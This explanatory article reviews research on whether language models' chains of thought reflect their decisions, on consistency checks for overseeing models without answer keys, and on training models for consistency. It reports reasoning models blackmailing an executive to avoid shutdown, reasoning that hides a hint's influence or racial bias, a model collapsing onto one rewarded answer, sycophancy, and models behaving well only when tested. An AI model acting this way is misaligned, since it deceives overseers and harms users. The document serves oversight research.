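On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models tend to be less faithful, whereas Siegel and colleagues found them more faithful. The studies measured different things, and a large model may depend less on its written reasoning and still describe its decisions better. Lanham and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, which Siegel and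 colleagues call causal faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues used inserted words to test whether an explanation mentions what influenced the answer. They call this explanatory faithfulness, and it is closer to the meaning used here.

### Resampling from one sentence onward

A chain of thought is one random draw from the many a model could have written, so a sentence in it may have little to do with how the model usually decides. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures a sentence's effect by keeping the text before it and having the model write the rest 100 times. It then compares the outcomes when the sentence is present with the outcomes when the model writes something different in its place. Iwase and colleagues' prefix consistency also regenerates part of a chain, but only to see whether the answer returns.

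Their measure of the difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the outcomes are equally likely either way. For two possible outcomes, it is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

where q is the probability of one outcome with the sentence and p its probability without it. If a model approves a loan 70 percent of the time with the sentence and 40 percent without it, D is 0.19. If the rate falls only to 67 percent, D is 0.002.

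Deleting a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model often restates it later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea no longer appears, and call the number of attempts its resilience.

They applied the method to a scenario in which a model handles a company's email, learns that an executive is about to shut it down, and discovers that the executive is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, they took 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail. Some contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." It took about one to four attempts to remove these sentences, and removing them had an effect of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more.

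A reader who believed the stated motive would probably have misjudged what led to the blackmail. The experiment doesn't rule out self-preservation, though, because the news of the shutdown stayed in the prompt and could have influenced the model without appearing in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show what happens inside the model.

They also found a weakness in experiments that insert outside text. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on how often it occurred. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. A model may ignore text that doesn't fit what it was writing, so inserting mistakes, as Lanham and colleagues did, could understate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

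In another case study, Macar and colleagues examined how a hint affects a chain of thought that never mentions it. They asked a small version of DeepSeek-R1 each question 100 times with a professor's wrong suggestion and 100 times without it. This repetition made them less likely to mistake a chance change of answer for an effect of the hint. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that gave the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

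Macar and colleagues then copied the first sentence of each chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from it 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more of the chain, and rarely jumped at any single sentence. Because the rise began much earlier, a closing sentence that states the answer can't account for it. The hint also made the model write "Wait", which often marks a second thought, 30 percent less often. They call this nudged reasoning. The model does reason its way to the answer, but the hint biases which facts it recalls and when it reconsiders, so a reader looking for one false step might not find any.

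Their last case study shows how comparing many samples can uncover this kind of bias. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, based on eight résumés. The researchers changed only the name, to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and sampled 500 chains for each version. They grouped sentences with similar meanings and measured how each group affected the decision. For example, sentences describing a candidate as overqualified made rejection more likely.

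Given the same résumé, the model raised different points for Black women than for White men, and the differences tended to match the points' effects on the decision (correlation 0.25). On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5 percent of the effect of changing the name, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Resampling with one name would have shown which objections recur, but the researchers had to compare samples across names to see that the objections depended on the candidate's apparent race and gender.

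### Outputs and inner processes

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these don't measure faithfulness. Faithfulness concerns the process inside the model, but editing a prompt and reading the new answer only checks whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other. They call this self-consistency, using the term to cover more than agreement among answers. In their view, a model could pass every such test while using separate internal processes to produce its answers and its explanations. They ran several tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same property.

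Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that comes somewhat closer to the process behind the answer. It estimates how much each word of the question contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. If the answer depends mainly on the postcode and the explanation depends mainly on the income, the score is low. They consider a match necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, so they present this as another consistency measure.

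This argument limits what a passed test can show more than what a failed test can show. If changing the postcode changes the decision and the explanation mentions only income, the explanation has left out a factor that affected the decision, whatever happened inside the model. An explanation that passes may still describe a process that the model didn't use.

Evidence about the model's reasoning process has to come from its internal activity. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that the computation differed from the model's explanation, which described carrying the 1. In another test, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This shows that the model used the intermediate step of identifying the state,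 which written explanations could not have shown, however consistent they were.

Researchers used the same methods to check whether Claude's chains of thought matched its computation. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude computed the square root of 64, as its chain of thought indicated. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint, it sometimes worked backwards from the suggested answer. Their method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the missing calculation may have taken place undetected. In 2025, understanding a prompt of a few dozen words also took a few hours of human work, which is far too slow for checking everyday answers.

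### Useful without being faithful

An explanation can be good evidence for an answer even if it misreports how the model got there. Carrying the 1 is a valid way to add 36 and 59, so it justifies the answer of 95 even though Claude didn't use it. If a model says that 8,633 is 89 × 97, a reader who couldn't have found those factors can confirm them by multiplying, regardless of how the model found them. This works whenever the stated steps establish the answer and the reader can check each one.

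Checking the statements in an explanation doesn't work for decisions that weigh many considerations. A hiring manager can confirm that a candidate once held a more senior job, but not that the model would have counted this against a candidate with a different name. Every statement in the explanation may be true even if the choice of statements is biased. Checking also doesn't help readers who lack the expertise to follow the steps and so have to trust the process that produced the answer. They can learn more by changing the name or postcode in the prompt than by resampling the same prompt. This requires no answer key, only some idea of which influence to look for.

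## Using consistency where nobody has the answers

An overseer here is someone responsible for a model's answers who can't grade them, perhaps because the questions are too hard, experts disagree, or the answers lie in the future. The overseer may still know how two answers must relate. If a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning a World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage, because the team can't win without doing so. If the model gives only 40 percent for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

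A formal proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. It removes the problem for questions that such a proof can settle, but few questions in law, politics or philosophy are of that kind.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a general test from rules like the one about Argentina. Each rule has two parts: a relation P between questions, and a relation Q that must then hold between the correct answers. A model f is consistent with the rule if, for every set of questions x₁, x₂ and so on,

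P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

With paraphrases, P means that the questions have the same meaning and Q means that the answers are the same.

The first test used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any person. People can't reliably grade its evaluation of a difficult position, but even a beginner can see that some pairs of positions must have the same value. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting it makes no difference to the game, and nor does swapping the two sides' pieces along with the player to move. If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change the evaluation, and making the engine's own recommended move should hardly change it. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

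| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation changed by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | below 0.01% |

A change of 0.5 is large, equal to the difference between an even game and an expected score of 75 percent. The first row is highest partly because it records the largest change among several rotations and reflections. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning, but its estimate fell to zero after Black played the move Leela recommended.

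These failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6 when Leela searched eight times as many positions before each evaluation. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to make Leela's evaluations disagree more. It found some of the larger discrepancies up to nine times as often as random testing did. An overseer who tests a strong model on random cases may therefore see almost no violations even though many exist.

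For the forecasting test, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events from 2024 onward. The table gives the share of cases with what they call a strong violation.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases of a question get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall do so, such as the 100-meter world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
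| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explains only a small part of this. When the researchers asked the same question four times instead of paraphrasing it, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations. The high rates in the last row are harder to interpret. A strong violation of the first rule means that the two probabilities add up to a number more than 20 percentage points away from 1. For the last rule, the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 4 points is enough. GPT-4's 58.8 percent therefore doesn't show that it handled conditional probabilities five times worse than negations.

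In the bail test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to release each of 1,560 suspects based on their criminal records. The researchers then made each record better or worse, for example by adding earlier crimes or changing the charge from a misdemeanor to a felony. For 78 suspects, or 5 percent, the model denied bail on the real record and approved it on a worse one.

A program that denied bail to everyone would pass this test perfectly, whether or not any of its decisions were right. Fluri and colleagues stress that a model can still make errors even if no violations are found.

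### Forecasts that can be graded later

Forecasting questions eventually get answers, so researchers can check whether consistent forecasters are accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 they generated from news articles. All the events took place after the models' training data ended, and the researchers already knew the outcomes. They tested eight models, with and without a chain of thought, on ten rules of probability.

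Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite a probability of 0.6. One ticket pays $1 if the event happens, and another pays $1 if it doesn't. If the forecaster will buy them for $0.50 and $0.60, a trader can sell the forecaster both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the trader makes 10 cents whatever happens.

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the largest profit a trader can guarantee, but in a market where prices move as the trader bets. Moving the price of an event from F to p earns ln(p/F) if the event happens and ln[(1 − p)/(1 − F)] if it doesn't. In the example, the trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, so that they add up to 1. The total profit is then

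- ln(p/0.5) + ln(p/0.4) = ln(p²/0.2) if the event happens
- ln[(1 − p)/0.5] + ln[(1 − p)/0.6] = ln[(1 − p)²/0.3] if it doesn't.

The guaranteed profit is largest when the two amounts are equal, which happens at p = 0.4495, where each is about 0.01. The researchers count any profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is off from 1 by 0.1, but their guaranteed profit is 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive to errors near 0 and 1.

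By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, violated the negation rule on 52 to 58 percent of pairs and the paraphrase rule on 53 to 56 percent, depending on the source of the questions.

Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score for some of the rules. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

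| Rule | Prediction websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of inconsistency gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 for all ten rules combined. The models' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. Consistency therefore predicted forecasting accuracy better than MMLU did, though the size of the advantage depended on the measure. The study covered few forecasters, and the 0.92 correlation was the highest among the ten rules, so it probably overstates how well that rule would work on new models.

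The rules also differ in how easily a forecaster can satisfy them without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 50 percent passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It satisfies seven of the ten rules. It fails the conditional rule in the table's first row because it gives 0.5 for both events happening, and the rule requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This may help explain why that rule tracked accuracy better than negation did.

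Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by replacing them with the trader's consistent prices. The repaired forecasts were more consistent on the rule used for the repair, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Good forecasters may tend to be consistent even if consistency isn't what makes them good, so training a model to be consistent may not make it forecast better.

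These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they could help an overseer choose between two models before any outcomes are known. The researchers have published 3,000 checks for that purpose, on questions about events up to 2028. The correlations don't show how well a violation identifies which of a single model's forecasts are bad.

### Judging philosophical arguments

No future event will show whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but people who disagree about that can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects 951 critiques of short arguments about ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects. Six people with expertise in such questions rated the critiques from 0 to 1, though Emery Cooper rated almost all of them and the other five rated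 far fewer.

One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05, presumably because what Aunt Dahlia believes is a matter of fact. A second critique is that the other premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. It received scores between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 rated the strength of the first critique at 0.9, while the human raters rated it between 0 and 0.1.

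Cooper and colleagues score a model by whether it ranks critiques of the same argument in the same order as the human rater. Each pair in the wrong order adds the difference between its two human ratings to the model's error, and the total is divided by the number of pairs. If the human ratings are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 and the model reverses the last two, its error is 0.3/3, or 0.1. A model could do well for shallow reasons, because critiques written by models are disproportionately weak and long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong.

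Oesterheld then used the dataset to test whether models that judge arguments well also judge them consistently. Models produced 398 slight rewordings of critiques, and Oesterheld approved each one by hand. A critique and its rewording should get the same score on average, so each model scored each version 20 to 40 times.

An obvious measure of inconsistency is the squared difference between the two average scores. But averages of random samples differ by chance even when the model treats the two versions identically, so this measure is too high on average. Oesterheld corrects for this by subtracting the amount expected from chance:

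D = (x̄ − ȳ)² − (s²ₓ + s²ᵧ)/n

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average scores for the two versions, s²ₓ and s²ᵧ are the variances of the individual scores, and n is the number of samples per version. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.50, both variances are 0.04 and n is 20, the squared difference is 0.010 and the correction is 0.004, so D is 0.006. D can be negative for a single pair, but its average over many repetitions equals the true squared difference.

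A judge that gave every critique about the same score would have a D near zero without judging anything. Oesterheld therefore averages D over all the pairs and divides it by the variance of the judge's scores across the whole dataset. If the average D is 0.006 and the variance is 0.06, the inconsistency is 0.1. If the judge squeezed all its scores into a range a tenth as wide, both numbers would shrink by a factor of 100 and the inconsistency would still be 0.1. Oesterheld acknowledges that dividing by the variance favors judges that often give scores of 0 and 1, because their scores vary more, even if they are no more careful.

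| What varied | Correlation between inconsistency and error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 32 models, same prompt | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| The same, with one outlier included | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 116 settings of GPT 5 Nano | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 105 settings of Claude Haiku 3 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

One Qwen3 model was an outlier, about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Removing it barely changed the rank correlation, which rose from 0.35 to 0.36. But a correlation of 0.38 means inconsistency accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in error between models. GPT 4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

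The comparison between models may also reflect general ability, since more capable models could be both more consistent and better at judging. The experiment with GPT 5 Nano avoids this problem by keeping the model fixed and varying the instructions, worked examples and temperature. Its correlation of 0.24 is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. The true relationship could be stronger, because the measurements were so noisy that the margins of error for nearly all the settings overlapped. The Haiku result neither confirms nor rules out a similar relationship, and Oesterheld couldn't collect more data because Anthropic had retired the model.

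### An index of human expertise

Psychologists faced the same problem with human experts. No answer key exists for many professional judgments, such as how urgently a patient needs therapy. In 2003, Weiss and Shanteau proposed that a good judge must at least give different ratings to different cases and similar ratings to the same case on different occasions. Their index, known as CWS, divides the first quality by the lack of the second:

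CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is usually measured as the variance between cases, and inconsistency as the variance between repeated ratings of the same case, both calculated as in an analysis of variance. Suppose a doctor rates the risk to three patients twice, giving the first 20 and 30, the second 50 and 50, and the third 80 and 70. The patients' average ratings are 25, 50 and 75, so discrimination is 2 × (25² + 0² + 25²)/2, or 1,250. The six ratings differ from their patients' averages by 5, 5, 0, 0, 5 and 5. The squares of these differences add up to 100, so inconsistency is 100/3, or 33.3. The index is discrimination divided by inconsistency, or 37.5.

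Oesterheld's measure is similar but has inconsistency in the numerator. Weiss and Shanteau also count random variation around the same rating as inconsistency, while Oesterheld subtracts it and keeps only the effect of the wording.

The index is somewhat related to skill when correct answers exist. Twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from several distances, and those with a higher index, calculated from how far each ball rolled, tended to putt closer to the target (rank correlation 0.68). Among 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation between the index and accuracy was 0.46. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios, and found no significant difference in the index between the groups and no relationship between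 the index and flight experience.

The index can't detect a stable error. If the doctor in the example had read the scale backwards, so that the healthiest patient got 80 and 70 and the sickest 20 and 30, the index would still be 37.5. An expert who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature of the cases would also score well.

### How people respond to inconsistency

These measures help only if people act on them, and people may react to inconsistency in unhelpful ways. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted the wrong answer in 9. Participants later retried the same questions with follow-up prompts. Their confidence changed in 27 of 47 cases, usually upward, but they changed their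 answer in only 3. Some became more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which would also happen if it repeated the same error.

In the main experiment, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight yes-or-no style questions with the help of responses from an invented AI system called Theta, which got half the questions right. The researchers varied whether each response included an explanation and links to sources. They chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test, so participants had little knowledge to rely on. The table gives the share of participants who agreed with Theta.

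| What the response included | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and, when there was no explanation, lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Sources might have helped more if more people had used them, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

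Some explanations contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations had more than two thirds of South Americans living in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. So contradictions helped participants reject wrong answers, but most still accepted them, even though the researchers expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions.

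The size of this effect is uncertain because the contradictions arose naturally in the explanations for only 3 of the 12 questions, and those three may have differed from the other nine in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so Kim and colleagues couldn't test whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers.

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to resampling. They asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages written with ChatGPT. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The table gives the number of people whose first answer differed from the one in all or most of the passages, and how many of them switched to it.

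| Passages | Most common answer was right | Most common answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two, agreeing | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three, agreeing | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three, one disagreeing | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When nothing contradicted the answer, 95 percent of people switched to it, whether it was right or wrong. When one passage disagreed, 71 percent switched to the right answer and 69 percent to the wrong one. The people in the last column had started with the right answer, and more of them kept it when the passages disagreed. But disagreement also kept about as large a share of other people from correcting a mistake. The groups are small and all the results come from one question, so the two effects may be similar partly by coincidence.

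Lee and colleagues also asked three questions about the passages' content. After adjusting for factors such as the share of passages that were right, they found that people who saw two conflicting passages scored higher, but found no significant benefit with three. Some participants reported that disagreement made them read more carefully, while others counted how many passages gave each answer. One felt confident that the answer was Germany because it had appeared in two of the three passages.

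Both experiments suggest that showing people inconsistent outputs makes them more cautious. To decide which answer to accept, people also need some way to find the right one, such as a reliable source or an expert.

### What an overseer can do

An overseer can start by writing down rules that the correct answers must satisfy, then running the model on sets of related questions. It helps to include rules that a model can't satisfy by hedging or always giving the same answer, and to search for violations as well as testing random cases. If a set of answers breaks a rule, the overseer should send the whole set to an expert or decline to act on any of it, because the violation doesn't show which answer is wrong.

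This will catch some errors but miss those the model repeats consistently. As the financial exams showed, consistency is much weaker evidence of correctness than inconsistency is of error. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistical results for many genes and asked each to pick 20 borderline ones. Each model gave the same list in all ten of its runs. Riasat scored the lists against the output of a standard statistical program by dividing the number of genes in both lists by the number in either. Gemini scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 and Claude scored 0.

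Comparing the models with one another would have shown that at least two lists were wrong, but not which ones. In another task, Claude repeatedly listed 20 names that weren't in the table, which a simple check could have caught without knowing the right list. GPT-5.2's errors were less visible. Riasat used a single dataset, so these scores don't show how often such failures occur elsewhere.

To estimate how many consistent answers are wrong, the overseer can have experts grade a random sample of them. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and 1,000 of the answers break a consistency rule. The overseer escalates those, samples 200 of the other 9,000, and finds that 10 are wrong. The best estimate is then that 5 percent of the consistent answers, or about 450, are wrong. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 2.4 to 9 percent, or roughly 220 to 810 errors. Whether that is acceptable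 depends on what the answers are for. An overseer who needs the rate to be below 1 percent would have to grade about 300 consistent answers and find no errors, since a model with a 1 percent error rate would pass that test only about 5 percent of the time.

The overseer has to draw the sample from the same kinds of questions as the answers they want to trust, and repeat the check when the model, the prompt or the subject changes. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that graders should work out their own answers before reading the model's explanation, because an explanation makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer. A second model can't replace the graders, because different models make many of the same errors.

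For some questions, an overseer may be unable to grade even a small sample. The overseer can grade forecasts about the next few months, but the model may repeat the same errors more consistently when it forecasts the distant future. In philosophy, the best available substitute for grading is agreement with expert ratings like those Cooper and colleagues collected, and the experts may be wrong too. An overseer who can't grade any comparable questions can still reject inconsistent answers, but can't estimate how many of the consistent ones are wrong.

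## Training models to be consistent

A developer who can measure consistency can also reward it in training. Oesterheld, for example, hopes to do this in fields like philosophy, where nobody has a set of correct answers to check against. However, once a model has been trained to be consistent, its consistency may no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in 60 percent of its samples and Sydney in 40 percent. Two samples then match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. If the developer scores each pair of answers 0 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the model can earn a perfect score in three ways.

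| What the model answers | Consistency | Accuracy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra 60%, Sydney 40% | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Always Canberra | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "a city in Australia" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows have the same consistency score, although training has made the model correct in one, consistently wrong in another, and uninformative in the third. Adding accuracy to the score ranks the model that always answers Canberra first. But if consistency counts double, the total for the original model, which is sometimes right, falls to −0.36, below that of the model that always answers Sydney.

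### The case for rewarding consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that developers should train models on relations between answers. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss a fault that appears only in comparison, such as giving different answers to users with different opinions. Their general objective is to maximize

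L + λ × E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

where L is an ordinary training objective, φ scores the answers y₁ to yₙ to related questions x₁ to xₙ, E averages over the model's random samples, and λ sets the weight on consistency. As in Fluri and colleagues' tests, a relation between the questions requires some relation between the answers. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the answers satisfy it and −1 if they don't.

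One objection is that this only replaces one difficulty with another, since someone still has to specify the relations. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers agree is often easier than writing a correct one, and that models can do much of the judging.

They accept that a model could satisfy φ in useless ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they keep L in the objective. L can reward correct and specific answers, or it can keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. The second option doesn't correct a model that already tends to answer "Sydney".

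Consistency can also spread a false premise. In one example, a model learns the false claim that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. To be fully consistent, it would then have to reject true statements about the emperors who followed him.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge several other risks. Consistency might make a model too rigid for tasks where the context should change the answer, and human judges might reward explanations that merely sound plausible. Strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. They still expect that models that describe themselves reliably will be easier to oversee, but they don't propose making models perfectly consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig's clinical study found no sign that more consistent models were safer, which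 supports that caution.

### Rewarding the majority answer

The simplest consistency reward has no accuracy term. In *TTRL* (2025), a model answers each question several times, and each sample earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the same idea and repeats the vote as the model changes. According to the paper, the method should help as long as the majority answer is right more often than a single sample.

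Early results were encouraging. *TTRL* reports that a trained model can become more accurate than the majority votes it started with, and nearly as accurate as a model trained on the correct answers to the same questions. This is presumably because what a model learns from one question can improve its answers to others.

The reward can raise accuracy while making agreement useless for finding errors. Suppose that on 70 percent of questions, a model gives the right answer with probability 0.8. On the other 30 percent, it gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5 and the right answer with probability 0.3. The table shows what happens if training makes the model always give the answer that was most likely before training.

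| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 65% | 70% |
| Agreement where the majority is right | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement where the majority is wrong | 50% | 100% |
| AUROC of agreement | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Before training, a user who drew enough samples could have identified every question on which the majority was wrong. Resampling reveals no errors after training, because all of them are stable.

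*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of a model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right, and attributes the collapse in performance to this. But this can explain only part of the collapse. If the model settled on whichever answer was most likely at the start for each question, accuracy in the example would reach 70 percent and stay there.

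*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that when a model was rewarded for matching the majority vote among its own answers, its accuracy improved briefly, then fell almost to zero. Its answers became shorter, while its reward quickly reached the maximum. In one case, the model reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave 0 as its final answer. Because the votes come from the model itself, the majority answer can change during training. A model that answers 0 to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the full reward.

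*Co-rewarding* words each question in two ways and uses the model's majority answer to each wording as the training target for the other. This made training more stable and usually gave better results than majority voting, even when the voting method trained on both wordings. It can't correct an error that the model makes on both wordings.

Later work suggests that collapse is common but not inevitable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained several small models for longer on their own majority answers. All of them eventually got worse or collapsed except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialized in mathematics, when it trained on mathematics problems. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence instead of the majority vote.

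*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes wrong votes that reflect the model's own preference from those caused by drawing too few samples. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still an open question when training without correct answers works. The paper also cites studies in which models improved under rewards unrelated to correctness, or because they had already seen the test questions. An early gain therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the votes.

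### Training against flattery

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a natural target for consistency training because a user's opinion about a factual question shouldn't change the answer. A developer can ask the same question with and without the opinion and reward the model for giving the same answer both times.

Pres and colleagues cite two studies with opposite findings. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond the same way to a prompt whether or not it contained a misleading cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models deliberately given a fault for study.

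Both results are possible because the effect depends on which answers the developer compares. Suppose a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion in 70 percent of its samples, but usually answers correctly when the user expresses no opinion. Training it to copy its answer to the neutral prompt would make it give in less often. Rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its samples on the opinionated prompt would push the 70 percent toward 100. A developer therefore needs some reason to trust the answer that the others have to match. The amplification in Africa and Mani's experiments may have arisen in a different way.

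### Making related answers fit an explanation

Developers can also train a model so that its explanations fit its other answers. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It describes a model that answers yes when asked whether sparrows can fly, explaining that all birds can fly, but answers no when asked about penguins.

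For the training data, GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions that an explanation seemed to answer, and Claude 2 gave answers consistent with the explanation. In the paper's illustration, the new answer is that all birds can fly, so penguins can fly. This removes the contradiction by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, when it would have been better to correct the explanation.

Researchers trained Llama 2 13B on four question sets and tested it on seven others. They measured consistency as the share of the model's follow-up answers that matched what a reader would expect from its explanation, using another model in place of the reader.

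| | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four training sets | 66.7% | 73.3% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Seven new sets | 76.1% | 79.4% | 66.5% | 68.8% |

The gain in consistency carried over to all seven new question sets, but accuracy rose by 7 to 9 points on three of them and fell by about 3 to 4 points on three others, though each fall is small enough to be due to chance. Across the question sets, the correlation between improvements in consistency and accuracy was almost exactly zero.

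Some of the extra accuracy may have come from GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were stronger than the model they helped train. When Chen and colleagues had Llama 2 write its own training data for one question set, the model's consistency rose by 4.4 percent but its accuracy fell by 5.4 percent.

Their study also offers a rare check on whether consistency remains informative after training. On the new question sets, the correlation between the consistency of an explanation and the correctness of its answer averaged 0.10 before training and 0.19 afterward, because consistency had improved more for right answers than for wrong ones. Consistency therefore became slightly more informative, unlike in the majority-vote example, but a correlation of 0.19 is still far too weak to show which answers to trust.

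### Training a model to describe itself

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the position paper's proposal that compares a model's description of its behaviour with the behaviour itself. The developer can change the description to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the description, or both.

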